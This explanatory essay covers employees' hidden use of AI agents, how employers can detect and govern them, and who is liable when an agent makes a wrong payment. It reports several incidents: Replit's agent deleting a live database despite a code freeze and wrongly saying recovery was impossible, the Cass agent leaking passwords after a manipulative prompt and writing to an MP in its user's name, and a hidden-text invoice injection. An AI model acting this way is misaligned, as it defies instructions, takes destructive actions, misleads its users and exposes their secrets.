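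Schilke and Reimann also found that people lose more trust when somebody else exposes their AI use than when they disclose it themselves. This ought to favour honesty, but only if exposure is likely. Let *D* be the trust Dana loses by disclosing, *E* the trust Dana loses if somebody else finds out, and *p* the chance of that happening. Hiding costs Dana less on average when

*p* × *E* < *D*, or *p* < *D*/*E*.

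If exposure would hurt Dana twice as much as disclosure, Dana is better off hiding the agent use as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. The formula leaves out Dana's conscience, but it shows what an employer can change. Monitoring raises *p*, punishment raises *E*, and encouraging open use lowers *D*.

Employees may also benefit from hiding their use of AI. David Restrepo Amariles of the business school HEC Paris led a study of 130 mid-level managers at a consulting firm. Employees who concealed their AI use tended to get better evaluations, according to Workplace Insight's *People who hide their use of AI have their work taken more seriously*.

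Employees have other reasons besides lost trust for hiding their use of AI. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School writes in *The Economist* that some fear punishment for using an unapproved tool and others expect the company to keep all the gains. Hvylya quotes Mollick as saying that some "quietly work 90% less". A study by Eric Anicich and Jeslyn Brouwers, summarised in USC Marshall's *Why Are Employees Reluctant To Disclose AI Use to Their Bosses?*, found that employees who mistrust their organisation are less open about using AI.

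Many employees are in a hurry. Among the workers in Okta's survey who used unapproved tools, 80% said it was easier to use their own accounts and 78% said their team already did it. 57% found the approval process too slow or difficult, and 49% said the approved tools didn't meet their needs. Only 6% said they hadn't known they needed approval, so another reminder of the rules would probably achieve little.

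### What an employer can check

Dana's company can start with the records its identity provider already keeps, which list each application that employees have connected through it, the application's permissions and who agreed to them. An administrator can review the list, remove any application nobody can explain, and require approval for new connections. If an unfamiliar application has been able to read and send Dana's mail since March, the administrator has reason to ask Dana about it. The entry doesn't prove that Dana is using an agent, because a calendar tool may need the same permissions.

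The company can also manage its staff's work devices. Management software lists the programs on a laptop and can block those the company hasn't approved. This is much less intrusive than recording Dana's screen, since the list shows which programs are installed and not what Dana does with them. The software doesn't cover Dana's own phone or home computer, which the company has little business inspecting, but the company can let only managed devices open the finance system.

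Some login methods require a person to be present. A security key, for instance, is a small device that an employee must touch to sign in, so a program that has only the employee's password can't get in. The finance system can require another touch before anyone changes a supplier's bank details. Each touch shows that somebody with the key was there at that moment, but not who did the work afterward. Requiring one at every step would lead to the reflexive approvals that NIST warns about.

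Reviewing the work is useful in all four cases, because a wrong payment is a problem whether a person or an agent prepared it. A manager can pick ten payments a month and ask Dana to explain them. The explanations help show whether an employee who uses an agent still checks its work, because someone who stopped looking months ago can't explain why a payment went to a new account. Shibu describes this kind of review of a $290,000 report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for the Australian government. Without needing to monitor anyone's computer, an outside researcher found at least 20 AI errors in the report, including citations of academic papers that didn't exist. Deloitte refunded part of the fee.

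Guessing from writing style is a bad way to identify employees who secretly hand their work to agents. In the HEC Paris study, 44% of managers suspected that ChatGPT had been used in work done without it. At that rate, managers at a company with 950 honest employees would wrongly suspect 418 of them.

### Why half of the alarms could be false

A company may want software that combines such signals and flags employees who seem to be running hidden agents. Suppose it has 1,000 employees, 50 of whom run one. The software correctly flags 90% of those 50 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 950.

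| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs a hidden agent | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Doesn't run one | About 48 | About 902 | 950 |
| Total | About 93 | About 907 | 1,000 |

The detector finds 45 of the 50 agents, which sounds impressive. But 5% of 950 is 47.5, so slightly more than half of the flagged employees have done nothing. The chance that a flagged employee really runs a hidden agent is

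(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.49.

The false alarms come from the size of the honest group. A small error rate applied to 950 people produces as many flags as a high success rate applied to 50. The 50 is only an assumption, since no survey has measured the true number, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Situation | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
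|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 45 | About 48 | 49% |
| Only 10 employees run hidden agents | 9 | About 50 | 15% |
| The detector wrongly flags 1% instead of 5% | 45 | About 10 | 83% |
| A second, independent check with the same accuracy must agree | About 41 | About 2 | 94% |

A second check helps a great deal, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the detector flags Dana for working at unusual speed and a second program also measures speed, both will flag Dana whether or not Dana has an agent. Asking Dana about the work, or looking for an unexplained application in the list of connections, is much closer to an independent check. Requiring confirmation also means the company misses about nine or ten of the 50 agents instead of five.

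Running the detector every month makes things worse. If the false alarms fell on honest employees at random, about 437 of the 950 would receive at least one in a year (950 × (1 − 0.95¹²)). In practice they would probably keep falling on the same people, such as a clerk who dictates because of an injured wrist or one who wrote a legitimate spreadsheet macro. Fewer people would then be under suspicion, but they would have to defend themselves every month, and the company may be discriminating against them if a disability explains the pattern.

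A vendor's claim that its detector of hidden agent use has "90% accuracy" doesn't tell a company much. The company needs to know the false-alarm rate among staff like its own, which the vendor can measure only by testing the detector on employees known not to use hidden agents. A flag can justify a conversation but not a dismissal, because a company that dismissed everyone flagged would lose more honest employees than dishonest ones.

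### Bans, monitoring, disclosure and an easier approved route

Tangermann describes the head of a recruiting company who banned AI-generated text in internal messages, and another chief executive who threatened to fire the next person to send unedited ChatGPT output. Both bans are an understandable response to tedious writing, but they would not address an agent with a work login.

A ban works best when it is narrow enough for everyone to understand. "Never give your work login to any person or program" is a good rule because an employee who breaks it can't plausibly claim confusion. "Don't use unauthorised AI" works poorly if nobody knows what the company has authorised. In Okta's survey, 65% of executives called their AI policies very clear, while 57% of workers found them unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Gillespie and colleagues found that only two in five employees reported a policy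 on generative AI. A broad ban also makes the consequences of being caught worse without making open use any safer, so employees who keep using AI have more reason to hide it.

Monitoring can deter people and help explain an incident afterwards. DTEX argues that without records of what users told an agent, a company may never learn whether a leak came from a faulty agent or a malicious instruction. Ordinary network monitoring might show that somebody downloaded sensitive files, but this won't stand out if the employee downloads such files every day. DTEX's argument is convincing for agents that the company provides, whose instructions it can routinely log. It is weaker as a case for watching everything that 1,000 people do in order to find 50, because of the false alarms and because constant observation erodes the trust of the other 950.

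Requiring employees to disclose their AI use may lead some of them to hide it. *Shadow AI thrives under punitive social evaluation* tested mandatory disclosure in three studies with 1,678 job applicants and 477 evaluators. The applicants completed a small job application with money at stake. Mandatory disclosure substantially reduced the visible use of AI, but some applicants then used it secretly. Human resources professionals, who didn't know which applications involved AI, gave the secret users' work the highest ratings. When knowledge of this trade-off spread, nearly twice as many applicants chose to hide their use.

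A job applicant deals with the evaluator once, while Dana would have to keep the secret for years. *When Hiding Hurts* surveyed 207 employees several times and found that concealing AI use was linked to less learning, stronger feelings of being an impostor and worse performance. This result and the applicants' high ratings could both hold, because AI may improve a single piece of work while secrecy wears the employee down over months. The survey also can't rule out that struggling employees are more likely to hide their AI use.

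A disclosure rule will work better if employees register each agent once instead of labeling each piece of work. In the trust experiments, the person judging the employee knew that AI had contributed. Dana's company mostly needs a complete registry of agents, so Dana could register the payments agent with the IT department and not have to write "prepared with AI" on every invoice for a manager who will think less of it. The HEC Paris researchers also recommend disclosure rules, even though they found that employees benefit from concealment. That finding is a good reason to pair any such rule with a promise about how managers will use the information.

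The remaining option is to make approved agents easier to use than secret ones. Dana would choose a payments agent from a short list and name a sponsor. By the next morning, the agent would have its own identity, a 5,000-euro limit and access to the right invoices. Dana would no longer have to pay for a private agent or move files around. This addresses the reasons that most of Okta's respondents gave. Okta also recommends this approach and sells products for it, but the reasoning doesn't depend on Okta's endorsement.

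Two findings count against relying on it alone. AMA's *Your Biggest AI Innovators Might Be Breaking the Rules* (2026), a survey of 1,365 professionals, found that unsanctioned tool use grew quickly even as companies managed AI better and employees came to trust their managers more. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees with AI training were more likely to report complacent or inappropriate use than those without it (63% versus 46%), and a gap remained after they accounted for how often people used AI. People who become good at using AI seem to want more than the approved tools offer, and some may feel entitled to decide for themselves.

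Making registration easy also won't persuade an employee who likes working 90% less. Registering the agent would reveal the free time, and Dana might reasonably expect to get more work for the same pay, or to lose the job. The company has to offer something in return, such as letting Dana keep some of the time saved, paying a bonus for an agent that colleagues can use too, or promising that nobody will lose a job because of an agent they registered. That promise costs money, and a company should make it only if it is willing to keep it, because if it breaks the promise even once, the whole department will keep quiet about their agents.

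For Dana's company, the best combination starts with the easy route and a month in which employees can register existing agents without punishment. Anyone who has shared a login would change the password during that month. Afterward, the company would use managed devices and security keys to enforce the narrow ban on sharing logins, and review its list of connected applications every quarter. It would look at an individual's activity only with a specific reason. No experiment has compared this combination with the alternatives, so the company should count how many agents employees register and how many unexplained applications it still finds.

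### What employers and workers can each fairly ask

The employer has the stronger claim on access. It answers to suppliers and customers for what happens in its systems, and it can't limit or stop an agent it doesn't know about. It also has a fair interest in knowing how long the work takes. If Dana's agent takes ten hours to do work the company budgets forty hours for, the company will hire, price and plan on false information. Mollick considers this gap in managers' knowledge one of the most consequential failures of companies' AI strategies.

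Workers can reply that employers created much of the problem. A company that tells its staff to use AI and then trusts them less for doing so is punishing them for following instructions. Employees who share a faster way to work also take a risk, since the company may keep the whole benefit and eliminate their jobs. Workers have a strong case against constant monitoring too, because most of those monitored have nothing to hide.

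Employers and employees both gain if the agent has its own identity, so their interests conflict less over logins than they seem to. Their main conflict is over the time the agent saves. Access controls can't settle that, so it belongs in negotiations over pay and hours.

### What the law allows an employer to monitor

European data protection law allows employers to monitor employees only for a defined purpose, as with agent logs, and only if the monitoring is necessary for that purpose. Employees must also know about it. Their consent usually isn't enough, because few people feel free to refuse their employer. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania*, a 2017 case about an employee's private messages on a work account, the European Court of Human Rights held that courts must ask whether the employer gave notice in advance, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.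 By that standard, a list of connected applications is much easier to defend than recordings of Dana's screen.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, employees generally have a right not to be subject to a decision with serious consequences that software makes alone, so a flag from an automated detector can't lead straight to dismissal. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems may also cover a detector that uses AI to evaluate staff. In Germany, the works council, which represents employees, has a say in introducing technology that can monitor them. US employers generally have more freedom, although some states, including New York, require written notice of electronic monitoring.

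The UK is considering new rules on workplace monitoring. Birketts, a law firm, notes that data protection, equality, employment, human rights and health and safety law already apply to it. The Department for Business and Trade's *Consultation on proposals regarding safeguarding the use of workplace monitoring technologies* ran from 8 July to 30 September 2026 and covers England, Wales and Scotland. BDBF's *Government launches consultation on regulating workplace monitoring technologies* describes options ranging from guidance or a statutory code of practice to a legal duty to consult workers before introducing certain technologies. An employer that ignored this duty might have to pay compensation.

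The consultation covers any digital tool that collects or analyses data about workers, which would include a detector for hidden agents. According to Pinsent Masons, another law firm, the government acknowledged the productivity, compliance and security benefits of monitoring and didn't say which option it preferred. A company that buys a detector now would be wise to consult its staff. It may soon have to, and staff are likely to know which harmless habits would trigger the detector.

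Employers already hold detailed records of how employees use approved AI tools. Illingworth (2026), in *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness*, points out that Microsoft's compliance software audits every interaction with its Copilot assistant and keeps a searchable copy of prompts and answers. These records may include an employee's questions about an illness or a complaint about a manager. Employees who believe the company reads them will find a private tool more attractive than the approved one. Illingworth found no case of an employer disciplining someone for what they typed into a company AI tool.

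Employers can mishandle misconduct investigations, as a case about ordinary messages shows. After one report of misuse at its Dundee call centre, BT went through three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two employees for gross misconduct. Both won unfair dismissal claims, and the judge found that the managers had approached the matter "with a completely closed mind". The employees were awarded £26,396 and £31,553.

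A manager who receives an alert about Dana could easily make the same mistake, especially if the vendor has described the detector as 90% accurate. In a fair process, the company would tell Dana what the software flagged, let Dana explain it, and have someone other than the accusing manager review the evidence. If the company has reason to think an outside agent has Dana's login, it can replace the password and end the open sessions that same hour as a precaution, before anyone decides whether Dana did something wrong.

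## Deciding who is responsible when an agent causes harm

If the records show that the payments agent made the 12:40 payment and that Dana didn't enter it by hand, the company still has to decide who is responsible for the 4,800-euro loss. The agent can't be, because it has no money and no legal standing. Flanagan considers liability perhaps the most compelling reason to identify agents, since anyone settling a dispute needs to know which parties took part, what authority they had and what they did. Those facts narrow down who should be held responsible but don't settle it.

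### Causing, authorising, supervising and paying

"Who is responsible?" can mean four things: whose act or omission led to the loss, who gave permission for the action, who should have been watching, and who has to cover the cost. The answers often differ. If Dana mistypes an account number, Dana causes the loss, but the employer normally pays for it.

| Candidate | What it controls | When it bears some responsibility |
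|---|---|---|
| The employee (Dana) | The instruction, and any approval Dana gives | Dana gave a careless instruction or ignored a clear warning |
| The sponsor | Whether the company keeps using the agent, and for what | The sponsor approved a risky use or let the agent run after learning of a problem |
| The employer | Permissions, systems, training and staffing | It gave the agent too much access or left out a sensible check |
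| The agent's developer | The program around the model, its tools and its default settings | The program didn't do what the developer promised, or had a flaw the developer should have fixed |
| The model's developer | The model's training and what customers learn about it | It misdescribed the model or changed it without notice |
| An outside attacker | The forgery or theft | Always, though the company may never find the attacker |

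Several parties can be responsible for the same harm. If a thief robs a company that left its safe open, the thief is guilty, but the company is also responsible for being careless.

### From evidence to responsibility

A company can work through an incident in this order:

1. **Stop the harm and save the evidence.** The company suspends the agent, withdraws its credentials and asks the bank to recall the payment. It copies the logs, the agent's inputs and the model version before anyone changes them.
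2. **Identify who acted.** The investigator finds out which credential made the payment and who could have used it.
3. **Find the first wrong step.** Working back from the payment, the investigator looks for the earliest departure from what the company intended. It might be an instruction, a permission, a document or the model's own choice.
4. **Compare the action with the authority.** Somebody granted the permission that allowed the payment. The investigator asks that person whether they meant to allow a payment like this one.
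5. **Ask who could have prevented it.** For each candidate, the investigator asks whether they knew or should have known about the risk, and whether they had the power and the time to reduce it.
6. **Settle who pays.** This depends on contracts, insurance and law, and may have little to do with who made the mistake.
7. **Assign the repairs.** Each one gets a named person and a date.

The fifth step matters most for fairness. If Dana noticed in June that the agent's limit was too high but had no power to change it, Dana did enough by reporting it.

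Hindsight makes almost any precaution look obvious, so the investigator needs a way to judge which ones were reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand proposed a test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose a call to a supplier costs the company 8 euros of a clerk's time, and one in 500 changes of bank details is fraudulent. For a 4,800-euro invoice, the expected loss, *P* × *L*, is 9.60 euros, so the company should call. If the account hasn't changed and the chance of fraud is one in 100,000, *P* × *L* is about 5 cents, and nobody could reasonably expect a call. *P* is the least reliable part of the calculation, because few companies know how often their agents go wrong.

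Many investigations will get stuck at the second step. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. When the records can't show who acted, the doubt should count against whoever decided how the agent would sign in. If the employer told Dana to let the agent use Dana's login, it can't fairly hold Dana responsible for every payment made with that login. But the doubt should count against Dana if Dana set up the agent in secret.

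### Three versions of the wrong payment

In the first version, Dana gives a bad instruction. The chat record shows that Dana told the agent to pay an invoice into account 7714. Dana had copied the number from the wrong line of a list, and the account belongs to a different supplier, which the company has approved but never paid.

Dana caused this loss, and the agent did as it was told. But clerks will sometimes copy the wrong line, so the employer should ask why nothing caught the error. A rule that permits payments to "already verified" accounts would have allowed this one, because the account had been verified, though for somebody else. The rule should tie each account to the supplier on the invoice. The company should treat Dana no more harshly than if Dana had made the same mistake without an agent. It can probably recover the money, since a supplier generally has to return a payment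 it wasn't owed.

In the second version, Dana's instruction is fine, but the agent's permission is too broad. The agent finds no bank details in the supplier's record, searches the mailbox and takes account 7714 from an old email. The account belongs to a former subcontractor. The agent has the `payments.write` scope, so the finance system accepts the payment.

Here the agent, not a person, took the first wrong step, so the investigator has to look at who granted the permission. If the sponsor asked for a narrow rule and an administrator set a broad one, the administrator made the error, and the company should have had a second person review the rule. If the sponsor chose the broad scope to save time, the sponsor is responsible. If the finance system offers nothing narrower, the employer accepted the risk when it connected an agent to that system. Dana could not see or change the permission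 and so is not responsible.

In the third version, which the full audit trail supported, a forged invoice misleads the agent, and somebody has altered the supplier's record to match it. A careful clerk with only the invoice and that record would also have paid, so it's hard to blame either developer. The thief is to blame, but the company should also ask who let six programs share the account that may have been used to change the record, and why nobody called the supplier about its new bank details. The bank's role needs checking too, because since October 2025 banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before a transfer. Businesses can opt out of this check for batches of payments, and if Dana's company did, someone there chose to go without its warning.

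If the invoice contained hidden text telling the agent to skip the supplier check, the agent's developer may share responsibility, particularly if it advertised protection against such attacks. The employer still can't call the attack unforeseeable. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes Cass, an agent that the mathematician Hannah Fry and the engineer Brendan Maginnis built as an experiment. They told it not to share anything sensitive with a man called George. Fry, posing as George from another phone number, claimed that the agent's memory was about to be wiped and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass handed over its keys and passwords, then posted them on a public website.

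Maginnis attributes the danger to the combination of private data, internet access and instructions from people who shouldn't be trusted. An agent that reads supplier contracts and opens invoices from strangers has all three. One experiment is enough reason for an employer to plan for such attacks, though it doesn't show how often they succeed.

| | Bad instruction | Too broad a permission | Forged invoice |
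|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by | Dana | The agent's choice, which the permission made possible | The thief |
| Authorised by | Dana | Whoever approved the scope | The company's payment rules |
| Should have caught it | The finance system's account check | The reviewer of the agent's permissions | Whoever handles changes to bank details |
| Pays at first | The employer | The employer | The employer |
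| May repay the employer | The supplier that got the money | The former subcontractor | The thief, an insurer, or a bank or vendor that broke a duty |

### Four real incidents

| Incident | Whose credential or access | What the records showed | Who accepted blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database deletion, July 2025 | The coding agent's access to a customer's live database | The agent deleted data and gave wrong information about recovering it | Replit's chief executive |
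| Salesloft Drift token theft, August 2025 | Tokens issued to the Drift application | Large exports through Drift's connection, using unfamiliar software and addresses | Cloudflare, a customer, towards its own customers |
| AWS disruption, December 2025 | An engineer's role | Amazon's public statement cites a misconfigured role but includes no logs | Amazon, which called it "user error" |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Credentials stolen from employees | A five-month intrusion that made use of an internal AI tool | Binance, which promised to cover customers' losses |

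The Replit case is the simplest. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, declared a "code freeze", meaning that nothing should change, during a 12-day trial of Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin then got a message from the agent that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. Someone who believed the message might have given up on recoverable data.

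Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". NDTV reports that he also promised a refund and an investigation. Masad was right to accept the blame, because Lemkin had given the correct instruction but could not enforce it, while Replit could separate the agent's test database from the live one, and later did.

In the Drift case, the harm came from stolen tokens, not from a bad decision by the AI. Drift is a chat tool for company websites, and its maker, Salesloft, held tokens that let it read customers' records in Salesforce, a sales database. Larsen, Lin and colleagues found in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (2025) that a thief used the tokens to export data from many companies between 8 and 18 August and searched it for more passwords and keys. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked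 the tokens on 20 August.

The thief's requests appeared in a customer's Salesforce log under the name of Drift's connection, so Larsen and colleagues published other signs of the thief, such as the names of the programs that sent the requests and addresses belonging to Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The thief had deleted the query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs. On 28 August the investigators confirmed that the thief had also used Drift's email tokens, so a company that had ended its inquiry a week earlier would have done so too soon.

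Salesloft said that the thief had taken the tokens from Drift's cloud environment. At the time of CyberScoop's report, the company hadn't explained how the thief got in or why it stored the tokens there. Salesloft later said it had replaced credentials, improved its logging and limited privileges to what each function needed.

The thief took data from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which found 104 of its own API tokens in that data. Cloudflare told its customers, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use". That statement doesn't excuse Salesloft, which held the stolen credentials. But Cloudflare was the right company to answer to its customers, because they had dealt with Cloudflare and may never have heard of Drift.

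The parties to the AWS case still disagree about the cause. According to GeekWire, four people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role, "not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and that no customer had contacted it about it.

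Both accounts can be true, since the employees describe what caused the deletion and Amazon describes what permitted it. They largely agree on what permitted it. A company spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator, with the same permissions. Gizmodo adds that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people, but this one went through without it.

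Amazon's phrase "user error" is less convincing. Docker, a software company, argues in a blog post that giving an agent a human operator's permissions was a structural decision, made in a system that had always relied on a colleague asking "are you sure?" to catch mistakes. Amazon's remedy supports this reading, because the company made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If the whole problem had been one engineer's carelessness, retraining that engineer would have been enough. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a reason to prefer an explanation that clears the product.

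In a separate incident at Amazon's online store, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon again blamed user error and not AI, but this time it also said that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have. The person in charge of keeping the wiki current could also be considered responsible.

The Binance theft began with people rather than AI. Constantin (2026) reports in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* that an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool in June. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked with whom. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October they used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the systems of two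 wallet developers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transfers.

Neither Constantin nor Greig (2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*) reports whose permissions the AI tool was using. An investigator would need to know this to decide whether the tool itself had too much access or only passed on the engineer's. Ori Segal, a security executive, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that an overly broad deployment permission was also part of the attack.

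The first explanation of the theft was incomplete. Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October mentioned one engineer's compromised laptop, but four days later the company described a campaign involving several devices. If Binance had dismissed the engineer on 30 October, it would have punished someone before it understood the attack.

Binance apologised and promised to cover all losses. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it, but the thieves are unlikely to pay, whoever they are. Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion of the $6.34 billion by early November, so Binance will have to cover roughly $3.5 billion unless it recovers more.

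### The law as it stands

Otsuka and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous AI agents. Victims can still bring claims, because courts can apply the ordinary law on employers, contracts, negligence and defective products.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Effect on the 4,800-euro loss |
|---|---|---|
| Employer's liability for staff | Long established, with national differences | The employer usually bears the cost of Dana's honest mistakes |
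| Agency law | Long established, but written for people and organisations | The company can't shift the loss to the agent |
| Vendor contracts | Whatever the parties signed | Often cap what a vendor must repay |
| California's AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A vendor sued in California couldn't blame the AI's autonomy |
| EU's revised product liability directive | Adopted in 2024, for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 | None, because it doesn't cover a company's lost money |

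An employer is generally liable to outsiders for harm that its employees wrongfully cause in the course of their work. The rules on recovering that money from the employee vary. German courts usually spare an employee who was slightly careless, divide the loss for ordinary carelessness, and make the employee pay most or all of it only for gross negligence or intent. Under those rules, Dana would be unlikely to owe much for copying the wrong line.

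Vicarious liability depends on an employee having done something wrong. If the agent made the bad choice and no employee was careless, a victim has to show that the company itself was at fault, for instance in how it deployed or supervised the agent. The company can't avoid liability by treating the software as a separate party. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay.

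The supplier is also still waiting for its money. Paying a thief doesn't normally cancel the debt, so the company may have to pay the 4,800 euros twice. That can change if the supplier's own carelessness helped the thief. In *Beau Townsend Ford Lincoln v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), a buyer had wired the price of 20 vehicles to a thief who had broken into the seller's email. A US appeals court sent the case back for a trial to weigh each side's part in the fraud.

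Agency law governs people and organisations that agree to act for someone else, known as the principal. They owe the principal loyalty and can be sued for exceeding their authority. AI agents don't fit this law well, despite the shared name, because they can't consent to anything or pay damages. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

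Whether the law treats an AI agent like a human assistant or as an instrument matters when the agent exceeds its instructions. Fry asked Cass, an AI agent, to report a pothole. Cass sent a complaint to the local council, then wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. If a human assistant had done this, Fry could say that the assistant had exceeded Fry's instructions, and a lawyer would ask whether the recipient had good reason to believe the assistant was authorized. If the program is only an instrument, it's harder for Fry to disown the letter. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, automated programs can also form a contract even if no person reviewed it, so a payments agent that accepts a supplier's new terms might bind the company.

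A vendor, unlike its software, can be a legal agent. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a US federal court let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent for employers that used its screening software.

For Dana's company, the vendor contract will probably matter more than any of this. Business software contracts commonly limit the vendor's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. If 20 clerks each have a 30-euro monthly subscription, the limit is 7,200 euros, which would cover one wrong payment but not a day on which the agent paid out 25,000. To recover even that amount, the company has to show that the vendor broke a promise in the contract, and many contracts make the customer responsible for checking the output. The model's developer may have a contract only with the agent's developer, not with the company.

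The company has the most bargaining power before it signs. It should ask for a higher liability limit where the vendor holds credentials, as Salesloft did, and for prompt notice of security incidents and model changes. It should also secure a right to see the vendor's records, which it may need to prove its claim.

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The victim still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still argue that it didn't cause the harm, that it couldn't have foreseen it, or that someone else shares the fault. In the second version of Dana's payment, for example, a vendor could point out that the company had chosen the broad scope.

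The EU's revised product liability directive makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness. It expressly covers software, including AI systems, and the maker of a component, such as a model, can also be liable. A court may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. But only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury, damage to private property or the destruction of personal data. The directive would help a person injured by an agent-controlled machine, but not a company whose agent paid the wrong supplier.

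The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, so those claims depend on each country's law.

### The named person as scapegoat

Many of the arrangements so far link an agent to a named person, who may then be blamed when the agent fails, even if they had little control over it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its makers.

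Dana could easily end up in that position. If the company asks Dana to approve 20 payments an hour, Dana will miss a bad one sooner or later, and the record will show that Dana approved it. A sponsor who inherited the agent from a departing colleague and has never seen its permissions is in the same position. In both cases, the company can discipline the person without fixing the cause of the failure.

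The threat of blame also makes incidents harder to discover. Segal points out that an employee who ran malware during a secret job interview has a personal reason to stay quiet, because reporting it would reveal the job search. Segal has no information that this happened at Binance. The proposed remedy is for a company to announce in advance that it won't punish anyone for reporting such a mistake. Dana's company could promise the same to employees who report a payment that looks wrong, even one they approved themselves.

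Removing the names would be worse, however. An agent that belongs to "the finance department" can run for months after everyone has noticed that something is wrong, because each person assumes that somebody else is dealing with it. Greig reports that Binance lost valuable time because it had to devise procedures for revoking access while the theft was under way. Naming a responsible person wouldn't have solved that unless somebody also had the authority and a tested way to shut off access.

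The company should match what it expects of the sponsor to what the sponsor can do. The head of accounts payable can reasonably answer for the payments agent if they can see its permissions and recent payments, demand a lower limit, and stop it without asking anyone, and if they have a few hours a month for the job. If the finance director refuses a request for a lower limit, the company should record the refusal and hold the finance director responsible for the risk of keeping the higher one.

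The sponsor should also be judged on their decisions, not on every outcome. Suppose the sponsor reviewed the agent in October and asked for suppliers to be called whenever their account details changed, and those calls were made. If a thief finds a way around the calls in December, the sponsor has to explain what happened and make sure somebody fixes it, but does not deserve punishment. A sponsor who ignored three reports of payments to unknown accounts does deserve it.

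## Checking that the arrangements work

A policy may give Dana's payments agent a 5,000-euro limit and its own identity. An auditor can't tell from the policy whether the finance system enforces the limit or whether the agent still signs in as Dana, so the auditor has to test both.

The pass marks below are judgements for a company whose agents handle money, and they don't come from any standard. A company whose agent only drafts letters could set looser ones.

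| Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Look for agents missing from the register | No unregistered agent can pay anyone or change bank details. The company registers or shuts off any others within ten working days |
| Trace 60 random payments | The records alone show the person, the agent (if any) and the permission behind all 60, within an hour each |
| Attempt forbidden actions | The finance system refuses and logs every one, and an alert reaches a person within 15 minutes |
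| Use the agent's token on another computer | The finance system refuses it |
| Revoke the agent's access | The finance system refuses the agent within 60 seconds in every run, and no scheduled payment goes out |
| Remove an employee | Nothing acts on that person's authority once the account closes, and a new sponsor has accepted each agent that remains |

### Finding agents that nobody registered

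The first test is whether the register lists every agent, because an auditor who starts from the register can test only the agents the company already knows about. The auditor needs to compare the register with other records, such as the applications connected through the identity provider, the finance system's accounts and keys, and the company's spending on AI subscriptions.

Two lists can also give a rough idea of how many agents both of them miss. Suppose the identity provider's list reveals 20 agents and the spending records reveal 15, with 12 agents on both. The spending records found 12 of the 20 agents on the other list, or 60%. If they found 60% of all agents, the total is

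20 × 15 / 12 = 25.

The two lists contain 23 different agents, so about two are probably still missing. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't affect an agent's chance of being on the other. An agent that Dana pays for privately and runs under Dana's own password would be on neither, so the true number missing is probably higher.

The auditor should also check the register for agents that the company no longer uses. If one of them can still sign in, the company has a working credential that nobody is watching.

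### Tracing a random sample

The auditor should draw the 60 payments from the finance system, because a sample taken from the agent's log would omit any payment that was never logged. The sample has to include payments recorded under employees' names, since an agent using an employee's login may have made some of them.

If a share *p* of all payments is untraceable, the chance that a random sample of *n* payments contains none of them is

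(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 5% of the payments were untraceable, the chance that a sample of 60 would include none of them is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, and it would be lower still if more were untraceable. An auditor who can trace all 60 can therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of the payments are untraceable. For a sample of *n* payments that are all traceable, this limit is approximately 3/*n*.

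| Payments sampled | Limit if all are traceable | Limit if one isn't |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

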